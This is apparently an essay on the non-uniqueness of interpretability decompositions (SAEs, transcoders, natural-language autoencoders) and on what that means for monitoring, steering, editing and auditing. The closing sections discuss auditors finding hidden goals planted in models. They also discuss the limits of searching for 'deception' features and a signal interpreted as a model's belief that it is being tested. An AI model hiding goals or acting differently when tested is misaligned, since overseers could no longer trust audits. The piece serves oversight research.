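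*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends asking more probing questions when a network has several pathways that could each produce the behaviour, and restricting the explanations when too many models fit the data. Preferring simpler explanations doesn't always leave only one, since two equally simple explanations can be mirror images of each other. The paper also recommends running every method on altered networks, such as ones with random weights. This need not take much compute, since 20 such comparisons are enough for a p-value below 0.05.

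The paper takes the pragmatists' view that a network has no single correct explanation independent of purpose. But once the researcher has fixed the questions, the permitted explanations and the error measure, the best score is a matter of fact. This is a sensible compromise, though it leaves researchers free to choose a task on which their favourite explanation scores best, and the only protection is that readers can see the choice.

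### Faithful or merely clumsy

Olah suggests dividing worries about SAEs and transcoders into two kinds. Mechanistic faithfulness is whether the description matches the steps the network actually takes, and simplicity is whether it describes them in the cleanest way. A description fails on simplicity if, for instance, the network represents a quantity along a curve and the dictionary approximates that curve with many separate features. Olah regards this kind of failure as making the network harder to understand. A failure of faithfulness is worse, because the description may be false and may lead to wrong predictions on unfamiliar inputs.

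If this division holds, non-uniqueness is less worrying. Several decompositions could all be true, just as maps in miles and kilometres can both be accurate. This seems right for the circle of weekdays, since we can work out the same things from one set of four directions as from a rotated set.

In harder cases, we can't tell whether a description is clumsy or unfaithful until we say which inputs and interventions count, as Joshi and colleagues ask us to do. On the four familiar objects, "blue square" looks like a clumsy description of network A, since we can work out the effect of each colour and shape from the combined features. But the same dictionary gives a wrong answer when we insert blue alone, so it becomes unfaithful once we allow that intervention.

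Olah gives one reason for optimism. A transcoder has to match the network after every layer, not just at the final output, which leaves much less room for it to use a different method. If two sorting algorithms had the same contents in memory after every step, they would probably be the same algorithm. But the absolute-value example shows that a transcoder can still use a different method from the network's within a single layer.

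### When a substitute behaves like the original

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, raise a more general objection to replacement models. If the only test is whether the replacement's outputs match the original's, any mechanism that produces those outputs passes, so the parts we can read in the replacement may correspond to nothing in the original. Biologists who study mice to learn about humans face a similar problem, and have to argue that the two are alike in the relevant way.

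Interventions help test whether a decomposition reflects the network's computation. When Anthropic researchers prompted Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state containing Dallas, a transcoder feature for Texas was active before the output "Austin". They replaced it with a feature for California, and the original model's output changed to "Sacramento". If the transcoder had badly misrepresented the computation, the intervention would probably have failed. Šekrst and Geld accept the result as good evidence, but they point out that the features still belong to the transcoder, so the test only reduces the problem.

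Their main target is a newer method that describes activations in English. One network turns an activation into a description, and another tries to rebuild the activation from it. Suppose the description is that the activation responds to words like "sorry" and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. If the first half is enough to rebuild the activation, the second half could be false without affecting the score. Similarly, an SAE feature's label can predict when the feature is active but be wrong about what it does.

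The argument rules out inferring a mechanism from matching outputs alone. It is weaker when the substitute must also match intermediate activations and respond correctly to interventions, because each requirement excludes some alternatives. Researchers can at least measure these kinds of agreement separately. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) does so for open models that stand in for closed ones, and warns that two models can produce matching outputs even when different parts of the input drive those outputs. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) estimates whether two models share a mechanistic interpretation without first interpreting either one. This could be useful if many descriptions of each model are acceptable.

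### Which uses need a unique answer?

A question can have a definite answer even when the decomposition is not unique. The £7 café bill for one coffee and one cake did not determine either price, but two coffees and two cakes must cost £14 under every pair of prices consistent with that bill. Similarly, non-uniqueness does not undermine a practical use of interpretability if every decomposition in the equivalence class gives the same answer to the question being asked.

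Monitoring is the least demanding use, because a monitor only needs a signal that differs between, say, harmful and harmless requests. Joshi and colleagues point out that a linear classifier works equally well after any invertible linear change of coordinates, so the features don't have to be the network's own. The signal does have to keep working on new data, and they cite classifiers built on SAE features that failed when the data changed.

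Steering needs somewhat more. Joshi and colleagues suggest that researchers may only need to identify a subspace that contains the relevant concepts, not the directions inside it. Different directions could work equally well for making a model more honest, provided the researcher has checked their side effects across the range of steering strengths used.

They think that researchers need to identify individual elements to edit a network. For example, changing where a model places the Eiffel Tower without changing where it places the Louvre requires a part that carries the first fact but not the second. This does not require a unique decomposition of the whole network. But deleting a fact also requires finding every route by which the network can produce it, since a second route may take over when the first is gone.

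Whether an audit needs a unique decomposition depends on the verdict it has to support. One true explanation is enough to show that a model has a hidden goal, even if many others exist. Šekrst and Geld describe a test in which an automated auditor used English descriptions of activations to find the cause of bad behaviour that researchers had trained into a model. Those descriptions did not have to be the only correct ones, and the researchers could check the auditor's answer because they had planted the cause.

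Showing that a model has no hidden goal is harder. An auditor who finds no "deception" feature in one dictionary has learned little if another dictionary, equally consistent with the evidence, contains one. It is also hard to establish what a model believes. Researchers found an internal signal that rose and fell as expected when they made a test look more or less realistic, and interpreted it as the model's belief that it was being tested. As Šekrst and Geld point out, a signal for artificial-looking prompts would have changed in the same way. The two interpretations could lead to opposite predictions about a real conversation that looks artificial, so an auditor would need to know which is right.
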